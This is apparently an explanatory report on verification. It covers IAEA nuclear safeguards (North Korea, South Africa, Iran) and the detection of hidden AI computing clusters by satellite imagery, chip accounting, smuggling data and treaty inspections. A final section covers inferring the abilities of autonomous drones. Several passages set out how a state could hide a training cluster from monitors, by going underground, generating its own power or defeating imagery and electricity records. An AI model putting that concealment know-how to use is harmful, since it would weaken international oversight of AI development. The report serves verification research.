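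North Korea was an early test of whether inspectors could check that a state's declaration was complete. In 1992 its government said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Americium builds up in separated plutonium at a known rate, so the amount in a sample shows when the plutonium was separated. The IAEA's samples pointed to separations in three years. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had found that the declaration was incomplete but could not determine how much it left out.

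In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state may choose to sign. A state with the protocol must also report its uranium mines, its workshops for centrifuge parts, its exports of specialised equipment, research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to enter any of those buildings at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there. They can also visit other places and take samples there to settle a question.

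A government that signed the protocol could still lie on every form, but it would have to keep many more lies consistent with one another and with trade records and satellite images. Under the protocol, Iraq would have had to describe the calutron buildings at Tuwaitha falsely and hope that no inspector asked to see inside.

South Korea was an early example of the protocol bringing undeclared work to light. After the protocol took effect there in 2004, the government disclosed that scientists had enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium in laser experiments four years earlier without telling the agency. That is encouraging, but a government running a weapons programme would have had a much stronger reason to hide its work.

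### What "no indication" means

The IAEA's strongest statement about a state is the broader conclusion, which only states with both agreements in force can receive. According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the agency must first have done enough inspection work and dealt with any anomalies it found. It must then have found no indication of diversion of declared material, of undeclared production or processing at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere else. If it has also completed all its evaluations, it concludes that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities".

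While the agency is evaluating whether a state has undeclared material, it says only that the state's *declared* material remained in peaceful activities. A state without the Additional Protocol can receive only this weaker statement, even if it cooperates fully.

The broader conclusion is a claim of absence based on a search that found nothing, and the agency attaches no probability to it. Even a small error rate would matter across many states. If each of 75 broader conclusions had a 99.9 percent chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 7 percent. At 99 percent each, it would be about 53 percent.

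For 2024, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states with both agreements in force, including Morocco for the first time. For 2025, it did so for 75 of 138. Evaluations were continuing for the other 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad gives figures for the remaining states with comprehensive agreements in its summary of the IAEA's findings, *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*.

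| Agreements in force | States | IAEA's conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Both, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Both, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated protocol for small quantities | 11 | None |
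| Iran | 1 | None for material at several facilities |

The 11 states in the fourth row have little or no nuclear activity. Their old protocols suspend the inspections the agency would need to support a conclusion, so the agency no longer draws one.

A state can lack the broader conclusion without being under suspicion. The IAEA could not draw it for Ukraine because the war keeps inspectors from verifying some of the material Ukraine declared. The European Union attributed this to conditions outside Ukraine's control and noted that the agency had found nothing that raised a proliferation concern.

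### Sampling a list of containers

For declared material, inspectors can calculate how likely they are to catch a state cheating. Suppose a state declares 100 containers, each holding 5 kilograms of uranium-235. To get the 25 kilograms for a first weapon, it would have to empty five containers and falsify their contents. Inspectors check 45 containers chosen at random.

The first falsified container escapes if it is among the 55 they leave unchecked, which has a probability of 55/100. If it does escape, there are 54 unchecked containers among the other 99, so the second escapes with probability 54/99. Continuing in this way gives the chance that all five escape:

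55/100 × 54/99 × 53/98 × 52/97 × 51/96 = 0.046

The inspectors therefore catch at least one about 95 percent of the time.

The result depends heavily on how many containers the state has to falsify. If one container held enough material for a weapon, the state would have to falsify only that one, and the same 45 checks would detect the theft 45 percent of the time. In a store of 1,000 containers, inspectors would need about 57 checks for a 95 percent chance of detection if 50 were falsified, but about 450 if only five were.

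The calculation is also correct only if a check always exposes a falsified container. If the instruments miss one in five, the chance of detection falls from 95 to about 90 percent. A state might exploit this by taking 1 kilogram from each of 25 containers. Inspectors who check 45 would almost certainly pick at least one of those, but they would have to notice that a fifth of its uranium was gone. They therefore weigh and measure some containers precisely and give others a quicker test.

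None of this applies to a secret enrichment plant, because inspectors have no list that includes it. They could list every large building in the country, but the plant might be in a tunnel. Even if it were one of 10,000 listed buildings, 45 random visits would have less than a half-percent chance of finding it.

In practice, inspectors follow leads from trade records, images and informants, which is much better than visiting sites at random. But their chance of success then depends on what the state failed to conceal, and a careful government chooses its hiding place with the inspectors' methods in mind. So although the formula for a failed search still applies, inspectors have no trustworthy detection probability to put into it.

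In Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria, secret nuclear work came to light through a war, exiles or foreign intelligence services before the IAEA found it. That is a bad record, but none of the four had the Additional Protocol in force at the time, so it is weak evidence of how well inspectors detect secret work under the protocol.

Limited resources also restrict the search. In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That averages about 15 images per state, though the agency presumably acquired far more of some countries than of others.

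### South Africa opens its records

South Africa came closer than any other country to a full check of whether its nuclear declaration was complete. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material that autumn, but did not say that some of the uranium had been in bombs. Inspectors had to decide whether the inventory left anything out, even though the country had enriched uranium for more than a decade without outside inspection.

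They started by recalculating the output of the enrichment plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, from its daily logs. They could also test the logs with a material balance, because an enrichment plant does not create uranium-235:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

If there is less product in storage than the equation requires, either someone has removed some or a measurement is wrong. Errors in measuring the waste are especially troublesome because there is so much of it. Suppose a plant has left 390 tonnes of depleted uranium. If its uranium-235 content is really 0.45 percent and the inspectors measure 0.46, they will overestimate the uranium-235 in the waste by 39 kilograms, which is more than enough to hide a weapon's worth of missing product.

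In September 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it had found no evidence that South Africa's inventory of nuclear material was incomplete. Six months later President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. The agency's finding still held, because workers had removed the uranium from the bombs and South Africa had included it in the inventory. But the inventory, though complete, had not shown outsiders that the uranium came from weapons.

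De Klerk's government then let inspectors go anywhere. They visited the buildings where engineers had assembled the weapons, compared dismantling records with surviving parts, and watched South Africa disable its unused test shafts in the Kalahari desert. They also interviewed people who had run the programme. These former staff could explain gaps in the records, and inspectors could check whether their explanations agreed.

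None of this removed the uncertainty of about 25 kilograms, enough for one weapon, in the plant's output. South Africa had also destroyed the weapon designs before the inspectors came, so they could not check them. The open access was still important evidence that no bomb remained hidden. A government hiding a seventh bomb could have declared the other six, but it would have taken a large risk by letting inspectors question its engineers and choose where to look.

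### Uranium that nobody has measured

Iran has let inspectors see almost none of what they need since June 2025. The IAEA stopped verification there when Israel began bombing nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June (IAEA, 2025). The agency put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms when the attacks began. That stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. If Iran enriched it further and lost little in the process, it would have between ten and eleven times the 25-kilogram benchmark for a first weapon.

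According to Gulf News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's been unable to inspect Iranian facilities*, the IAEA said in June 2026 that it "cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month. The only nuclear facility they had visited since February was the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent.

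The agency has also never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying in November that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the bombing targets.

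Iran has no Additional Protocol in force, so the IAEA could not draw the broader conclusion about it even before the war. Now the agency cannot make the weaker statement either. France, Germany, Britain and the United States noted in June that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the declared material it was unable to verify, including the uranium enriched to 60 percent (British foreign ministry, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026).

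When the agency says it cannot verify the uranium, it is describing the limits of its own knowledge. Accusing Iran of diversion would require evidence that someone moved the uranium out of peaceful use. In a letter of January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without reports and access it would be unable to conclude that *no* diversion had occurred. The Iranian news site Tabnak published an unofficial text of the agency's November report, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Tabnak is not a neutral source, but it correctly added that the report does not prove diversion.

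Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is some evidence of diversion, though probably not much. A government that had moved the uranium to a secret workshop would keep them out, but a government might also do so to have something to bargain with, or because it feared that inspection reports would help its enemies choose targets. Suppose refusal is 95 percent likely if Iran has diverted the uranium and 70 percent likely if it has not. Refusal should then raise a 20 percent suspicion of diversion to about 25 percent. These figures are invented, and a reader who thinks Iran would gain a great deal by proving its innocence would lower the 70 percent figure.

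Satellites still provide some information. Grossi said in October that there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its bombed facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). This is fairly good evidence that the large enrichment halls at Natanz and Fordow are not running again. But satellites are nearly useless for tracking the 60 percent uranium, because about ten cars could carry its containers, and they cannot show what is inside tunnels such as those at Pickaxe Mountain.

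On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three countries voted in favour, three (China, Russia and Niger) voted against, and eight abstained. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), the board acted because Iran had failed to cooperate with an investigation of uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect that the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003. Iran denies having had such a programme.

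The traces are positive evidence that undeclared material was once at those places, so they bear on whether Iran's past declarations were complete. They do not show where the 440.9 kilograms are now. In the resolution, the board also asked Iran to take steps that would assure the agency of "the non-diversion of nuclear material", which suggests that the board had not already found that Iran had diverted some. Grossi has said that the stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs, but that this does not mean Iran has a bomb.

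Iran's foreign ministry spokesman replied that Iran had violated nothing and blamed the supposed violation on the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks explain why inspections stopped, but the investigation of the traces had already been going on for years, and the board had found Iran in violation on 12 June 2025, the day before the first strike.

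The dispute was still deadlocked in November. The four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*), while Iran's deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions had been met. If inspectors return, they will at least have a declared quantity to compare with what they find. But if some containers are crushed or buried, inspectors will have to decide, as in South Africa, how much of any shortfall is error or loss.

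### Who decides what counts as an indication?

Iran's spokesman also said that the referral would politicise the IAEA. Other countries have made a similar complaint about how the agency evaluates states in general. Since the 1990s, the agency has moved from applying the same checks to every facility of a given type towards judging each state as a whole, using all the information it has. Russia led the objections to this approach between about 2012 and 2014. Critics feared that the agency would be lenient with states friendly to the West, and that governments hostile to a state could influence its evaluation with intelligence that the state could not examine.

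The worry has some basis in the rules, since the agency looks for indications that "in its judgement" would be a concern. But uniform checks also have a serious weakness. In the 1980s, they took IAEA inspectors mostly to countries with large civilian nuclear industries, such as Canada, Japan and West Germany, while the agency missed the calutrons in Iraq. To find undeclared plants, an agency has to choose where to look, and that choice always requires judgement.

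The agency has responded by standardising the judgement. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the procedure. Staff first work out the paths by which a state could obtain material for a weapon, such as diverting declared fuel or building a secret enrichment plant. They then estimate how long each path would take, using a model of a secret facility with standard processing times. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia, and from the European Commission helped define this model. Paths that take two years or less count as near term, and those that take five years or more count as long term.

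Paths that are shorter or use more sensitive material get higher detection goals and more inspection effort. A team then chooses the inspections, images and other checks that should meet the goals. Several levels of managers and a committee review its plan. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the procedure to 45 states. It says the results are consistent and reproducible, and that it can treat states differently "without discrimination" because the goals depend on a state's technical capabilities, its safeguards agreement and the type of conclusion it has received.

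This answers the charge of favouritism well, though the evidence that it works comes from the agency itself. It answers the question of accuracy less well, because two teams that use the same model of a secret plant will agree with each other even if real plants look different, as Iraq's did. The detection goals are planning targets, and nobody has measured them against hidden plants.

The type of conclusion a state has depends on earlier judgement. A state with the broader conclusion can qualify for fewer routine inspections, which gives the agency fewer chances to discover that the conclusion was wrong. So far the procedure covers only states with the broader conclusion, and for almost all of them the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell. The agency is still adapting the procedure for other states, where a mistaken judgement would probably do the most harm.

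## Can a hidden AI computing cluster be found or ruled out?

IAEA inspectors start from a list of the nuclear material a government has declared. Nobody has such a list for AI chips, and no treaty requires one. Several groups have proposed international limits on training the most powerful AI systems. A state might break such a limit in a building that outsiders don't know about.

Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through it to adjust its internal numbers. Training the largest models takes at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, linked into a cluster that runs for months. Because chips differ in speed, the research institute Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second by the figure for one Nvidia H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. *How Much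 Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, warns that the unit leaves out memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

A big cluster is hard to run secretly because it uses so much power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads typically add about 30 percent to the computing equipment's power use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, which the owner has to remove. The 100,000 chips alone would give off about half as much heat as a reactor that makes enough plutonium for ten weapons a year. A centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for the same number of weapons uses only about as much power as 230 H100s.

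The owner also needs a large building, chips that only a few companies can make, and a workforce of engineers, electricians and AI researchers. In these respects a large cluster, unlike a small one, is more like a reactor than a centrifuge plant.

### What images showed at Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested what outsiders can learn from satellite images of two known sites. One was a 100-megawatt data centre that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before showed disturbed ground. On 21 April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by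 "steel structures", but it also postponed its completion date from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for a first phase.

The other site was Colossus, which the AI company xAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee. Its third electrical substation looked about as big as one that the local utility had rated at 150 megawatts. This suggested a similar capacity, and the utility's later figures matched that estimate. In April 2025, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although xAI's permits covered 15, according to the study. By October, a satellite image showed 12.

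Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, because the number and size of the fans indicate how much heat they can remove. For Colossus, this gave 200 to 500 megawatts, a range that includes the published figure of 300. The estimates are imprecise because nobody can see how fast the fans turn. TechSpot reports that fan speed alone can change an estimate by a factor of two.

According to the Federation's study, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because they reveal little about the number, type or power use of the chips. The study accepts that satellite images can't show chips inside a building, but argues that they can still verify construction and give a rough idea of capacity.

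Heim and Pilz's point about chip types matters because an analyst who estimated a data centre's power perfectly but guessed the wrong generation of chip could be wrong about its computing capacity by a factor of almost three. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Nebraska data centre has 199,000 H100-equivalents using 237 megawatts, or about 840 per megawatt. Epoch expects newer chips to raise this to 904,000 using 395 megawatts, or nearly 2,300 per megawatt, by the third quarter of 2028.

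Both sites had also been publicly announced before the study. Khazna claimed to have built more than it had, whereas a state with a secret cluster would claim less or say nothing. According to the study, analysts who don't know where to look may be unable to find even very large data centres in images, because the buildings can be too generic.

### Counting the world's chips

Another approach is to count all the chips that exist and subtract those whose owners are known. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) does this with Epoch's data. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. That leaves about 4.5 million, of which 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving on the order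 of a million chips unaccounted for.

They treat this remainder as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since a cluster can only contain chips that exist. But the remainder is not evidence of a hidden cluster, because every chip in it could be doing ordinary work, for example at a university or small cloud company that never published its purchases.

The limit is also very loose. A million H100s would use about 1.3 gigawatts, more electricity than a million American homes, so anyone hiding that many would have to spread them over several sites. Accounting is even less useful for ruling out smaller clusters. Ten thousand chips are 0.05 percent of the world total, so the count would have to be accurate to one part in 2,000 to show they were missing. South Africa's uranium accounts were accurate to only about one part in 20.

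Knowing who owns chips does not rule out a secret use, either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership rather than use, and a government could borrow chips from a company that had bought them openly. The data are especially vague for China, where Epoch AI (2026) attributes all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers collectively. Estimates based on demand for AI services have a different weakness, which is that nobody outside a secret project would see its demand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* puts government surveillance, military-adjacent and industrial uses at 45,000 H100-equivalents combined, but describes this part of the total as among the hardest to pin down.

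Far fewer AI chips have a known location than a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch has identified the facilities that house about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the total. TechSpot instead reports that obscure sites held roughly 15 percent of AI computing capacity as of November 2025, which implies that the other 85 percent had been located. Koopmanschap and Barten's version is more plausible, because Epoch's map started with little more than a dozen sites, which could hardly have held that much. Epoch has since extended its search, so the located share may now be higher than 15 percent.

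It is also unclear whether the 20.2 million are physical chips or H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave an earlier worldwide total of more than 15 million in H100-equivalents. If the newer figure counts physical chips, the million unaccounted for could have considerably more computing power than a million H100s.

### Smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so smuggling is one way chips can reach owners who do not appear in the records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an April 2026 estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing capacity. The top of the range is more than five times the bottom, which is understandable because everyone involved has a reason to hide the trade.

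In September 2026 Epoch added evidence from customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A sixfold difference in this product is suspicious, although two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. If servers cost about $40,000 per chip, the gap would amount to some 80,000 chips. That would be an eighth of the median estimate if all were H100s.

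Court cases provide better evidence, but about much smaller quantities. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a company in Texas, pleaded guilty to smuggling. US prosecutors said he and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging they had lied to suppliers about who would receive some servers. A charge is weaker evidence than a guilty plea, and neither case shows how many other smugglers there were.

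Smuggled chips may be in data centres whose locations are publicly known, because Chinese companies that train commercial models also want Nvidia chips. But smuggling does show that some chips are no longer at the locations listed in sales records, so the "traced to an owner" category is less reliable than it sounds.

### Why small clusters are hard to see

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can find most unconcealed clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts). Below that size, the chance of finding a cluster drops sharply because its cooling equipment starts to look like that of other facilities.

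| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling visible from outside | Where similar equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Tall cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Very large commercial buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

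A cluster of 10,000 AI chips fits into about 2,000 square meters, so its building looks far too small for its cooling equipment. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A cooling tower on a small building is therefore a useful clue, but 3 percent of a million small buildings is 30,000, so analysts also have to consider the size and arrangement of the towers. A cluster of 100 chips fits inside a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive equipment outside.

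Electricity records are also ambiguous. A data centre uses power steadily day and night, unlike an office, but so do smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A determined government could feasibly check every site in the larger size class, but checking every site above 0.1 megawatts would take far longer, and neither estimate includes buildings nobody has labelled as data centres.

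The 10-megawatt limit comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), which tried to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every facility above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four is too few to establish how bad the method is at small sizes, because a classifier that detected 30 percent of small facilities would still miss four in a row about a quarter of the time. The false alarm rate is just as important in a real search. Wrongly flagging one ordinary building in a thousand would produce a thousand false leads in a search of a million buildings.

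Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The limit will also change as chips improve. At the power per H100-equivalent that Epoch projects for Omaha in 2028, the computing equipment for 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 4.4 megawatts, which is within the range where Clymer's method has failed or has not been tested.

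### What a search that found nothing would prove

Suppose analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that a country has a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. If they search with a 95 percent chance of detecting it and find nothing, the formula for a failed search gives:

0.10 × 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.0055, or about 0.6 percent

If the cluster has only 1,000 H100-equivalents and the chance of detection is 30 percent, the same formula gives:

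0.10 × 0.70 ÷ (1 − 0.10 × 0.30) = 0.072, or about 7 percent

These inputs are invented, but they show why a claim of absence should specify a cluster size. The same search could justify saying that a country has no hidden cluster of 100,000 while barely changing the probability that it has one of 1,000. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power. An owner who could train one model across several sites would not need a large cluster, though sending data between distant sites slows training.

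An owner trying to hide a cluster could put it underground and generate the electricity on site, so even the first calculation assumes too much. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, enough for 100,000 H100s. They also note that methods for finding underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from other underground structures. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling equipment might help, but only if someone can place them near the site, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for finding an unknown one.

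Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with electricity records, which they treat as independent. That assumption is reasonable if the owner isn't hiding the cluster, but an owner who is hiding it will probably try to defeat both methods. Suppose images have a 70 percent chance of revealing an unconcealed cluster and electricity records have a 50 percent chance. If the methods are independent, both miss it 15 percent of the time, so together they detect it 85 percent of the time. If there is an even chance that the owner has defeated both, the chance of detection falls to about 43 percent. A search that finds nothing would then lower a 10 percent probability that a cluster exists to 6 percent, instead of 1.6 percent.

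Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one of 100,000 would be difficult. They call the effects of active concealment highly uncertain. Nobody has publicly tested a search against a large cluster built to evade it.

### A secret AI programme under a Beijing fortress?

In early 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of a 1,500-acre construction site south-west of Beijing, about ten times the size of the Pentagon. According to Taiwan News, US officials believe deep holes there will hold wartime bunkers for China's leaders. Renny Babiarz, the analyst who later studied the shafts at Lop Nur, saw several possible underground facilities linked by passages but said he needed more information. A former US intelligence official thought the complex would replace the Cold War command centre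 in the Western Hills (Global Construction Review, *China building doomsday fortress 10 times bigger than Pentagon*).

Joseph Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, suggested another purpose. In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Webster (2025) mentioned in passing that China "may be considering" using the complex for a huge data centre campus devoted to artificial general intelligence, which he defines as human-level intelligence. In a newsletter post, *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, he argues that the site is big enough, that its military purpose would explain the guards and secrecy, and that a nearby lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat.

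This evidence shows that the site would be a convenient place for a secret cluster, but not that China is building one there. A wartime command centre would also be large, guarded and partly underground, so these features are about as likely without a data centre as with one. If an analyst initially saw a 2 percent chance of a secret cluster, and generously judged the features 1.2 times as likely with one as without, the estimate would rise only to 2.4 percent. The site's size is almost no evidence of a cluster, because China has many other places with room for a data centre.

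Webster acknowledges that his non-specialist check found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. He adds that a government with a covert programme would conceal it, which is true but does not make the programme any more likely. The magazine article left out his caveat, so anyone who read only the article would not know how little evidence supported the suggestion.

The idea at least suggests things to look for, such as a large electricity supply, cooling equipment or water pipes to the lake. Heat released into the lake would also be hard to hide. If the lake held 3 million cubic meters of water, 130 megawatts would warm it by almost 1 degree Celsius a day until it lost heat as fast as it gained it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images with pixels as small as 3.5 meters. A lake that stayed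 unusually warm through the winter would be much better evidence than the size of the construction site.

### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

The smallest cluster a treaty must detect depends on what the treaty prohibits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes one of the strictest limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a ban on training runs above 10^24 calculations, with monitoring for clusters as small as 16 H100s. If each H100 performed 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a cluster of 1,000 would reach that limit in about a month, and satellites would probably miss it. Two other proposals ban training runs above 10^27 calculations. At the same speed, even 100,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach that limit, so searchers would have a far larger cluster to look for and more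 time to find it.

A lower limit catches more of the dangerous training but is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this problem to get worse because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations.

Their main answer is to control the supply of chips. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored building, where they could use cameras and power meters to check what it was doing. The operator could switch everything off if those checks failed. If that worked, searchers would only need to find the chips that already existed when the treaty began, though a state could still withhold some of those.

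Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more optimistic. They propose six largely independent layers of checks and argue that any one of them could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. Three layers are based on security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that record things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence agencies. They treat satellite images only as a supplement. The disagreement is partly about scale, because Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

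They admit that owners could probably evade the technical layers until much more research has been done. They call the effectiveness of all three personnel-based layers unclear, since whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain, and interviews depend on how well the accomplices can lie. Scher and colleagues likewise give interviews only a supporting role, but they expect whistleblowers to come forward because states would probably sign such a treaty only if fear of AI were already widespread. That is plausible in general, but a government planning to cheat would choose staff who did not share the fear. Scher and colleagues also suggest sting operations, in which officials pose as dealers to catch buyers of unmonitored chips.

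Insiders are also more likely to expose a larger project. If each person who knew about a secret cluster had an independent 0.5 percent chance of reporting it each year, the chance of at least one report in a year would be 63 percent with 200 people but only about 10 percent with 20. Real insiders' decisions to report are not independent, because the same threats and loyalties affect them all. An informant may also be lying, as Curveball was.

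If a report named an address, inspectors could check it. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, in which inspectors ask to enter a suspected site. Once inside, they could count the chips, which no satellite can do. An owner with enough warning could remove the chips first, and chips leave no radioactive particles behind. But 10,000 H100s fill 1,250 of Nvidia's standard servers, and the owner would still have to explain the emptied hall's power supply and cooling plant.

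## How can outsiders tell what an undisclosed AI system can do?

Inspectors inside a hidden AI cluster could count its chips, but the count would not show what the chips were running. Software is harder to infer than hardware because the same hardware can run different programs. A centrifuge can enrich uranium and do little else, and a missile's engine limits its range. But what a server or a drone's computer does depends on its current program, which the owner can replace in minutes without changing anything visible from outside. A drone recovered in June may therefore reveal little about what an identical one launched in July can do.

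People also use "autonomous" for several abilities. A drone may navigate by comparing its camera view with stored pictures of the ground, lock onto a target that an operator has already chosen, or choose the target itself. Until the summer of 2026, locking onto an operator's target was the only large-scale use of machine vision in the war in Ukraine, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. A camera and a small computer are enough for all three abilities, so the wreckage can look much the same.

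### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a United Nations panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described attacks on the retreating forces of Khalifa Haftar, a Libyan commander. The panel mentioned the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, and many news outlets took this to mean that an autonomous weapon might have killed people for the first time.

The panel's wording, which ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints, is less clear than that. The panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down and "remotely engaged" Haftar's forces. The "or" leaves open which of them attacked, and "remotely engaged" could describe a drone with an operator. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", which describes a capability but doesn't show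 whether they used it on a particular day.

KPBS (2021) reported that the Kargu-2 can work both autonomously and manually, so even a video of one hitting a truck would not show which mode it was in. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

STM, which makes the Kargu-2, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. But STM had advertised the drone's machine learning and image processing. It had a commercial reason to emphasize the drone's capabilities before the UN report and a good reason to play them down afterwards, so neither the advertising nor the denial is strong evidence. The panel gave good grounds for thinking that Kargu-2s were in Libya, but it did not establish that one of them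 chose a target and attacked it without an operator. Establishing that would have required a flight record, the drone's software or a recording of its radio traffic.

### Reading a Russian drone

Ukrainian investigators have had more evidence to examine, because many Russian drones come down partly intact. In June 2025 they took apart a new version of the Shahed, a long-range attack drone. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that it carried an infrared camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer designed for AI and video. By August 2026 investigators had linked the Jetson Orin to four families of Russian weapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

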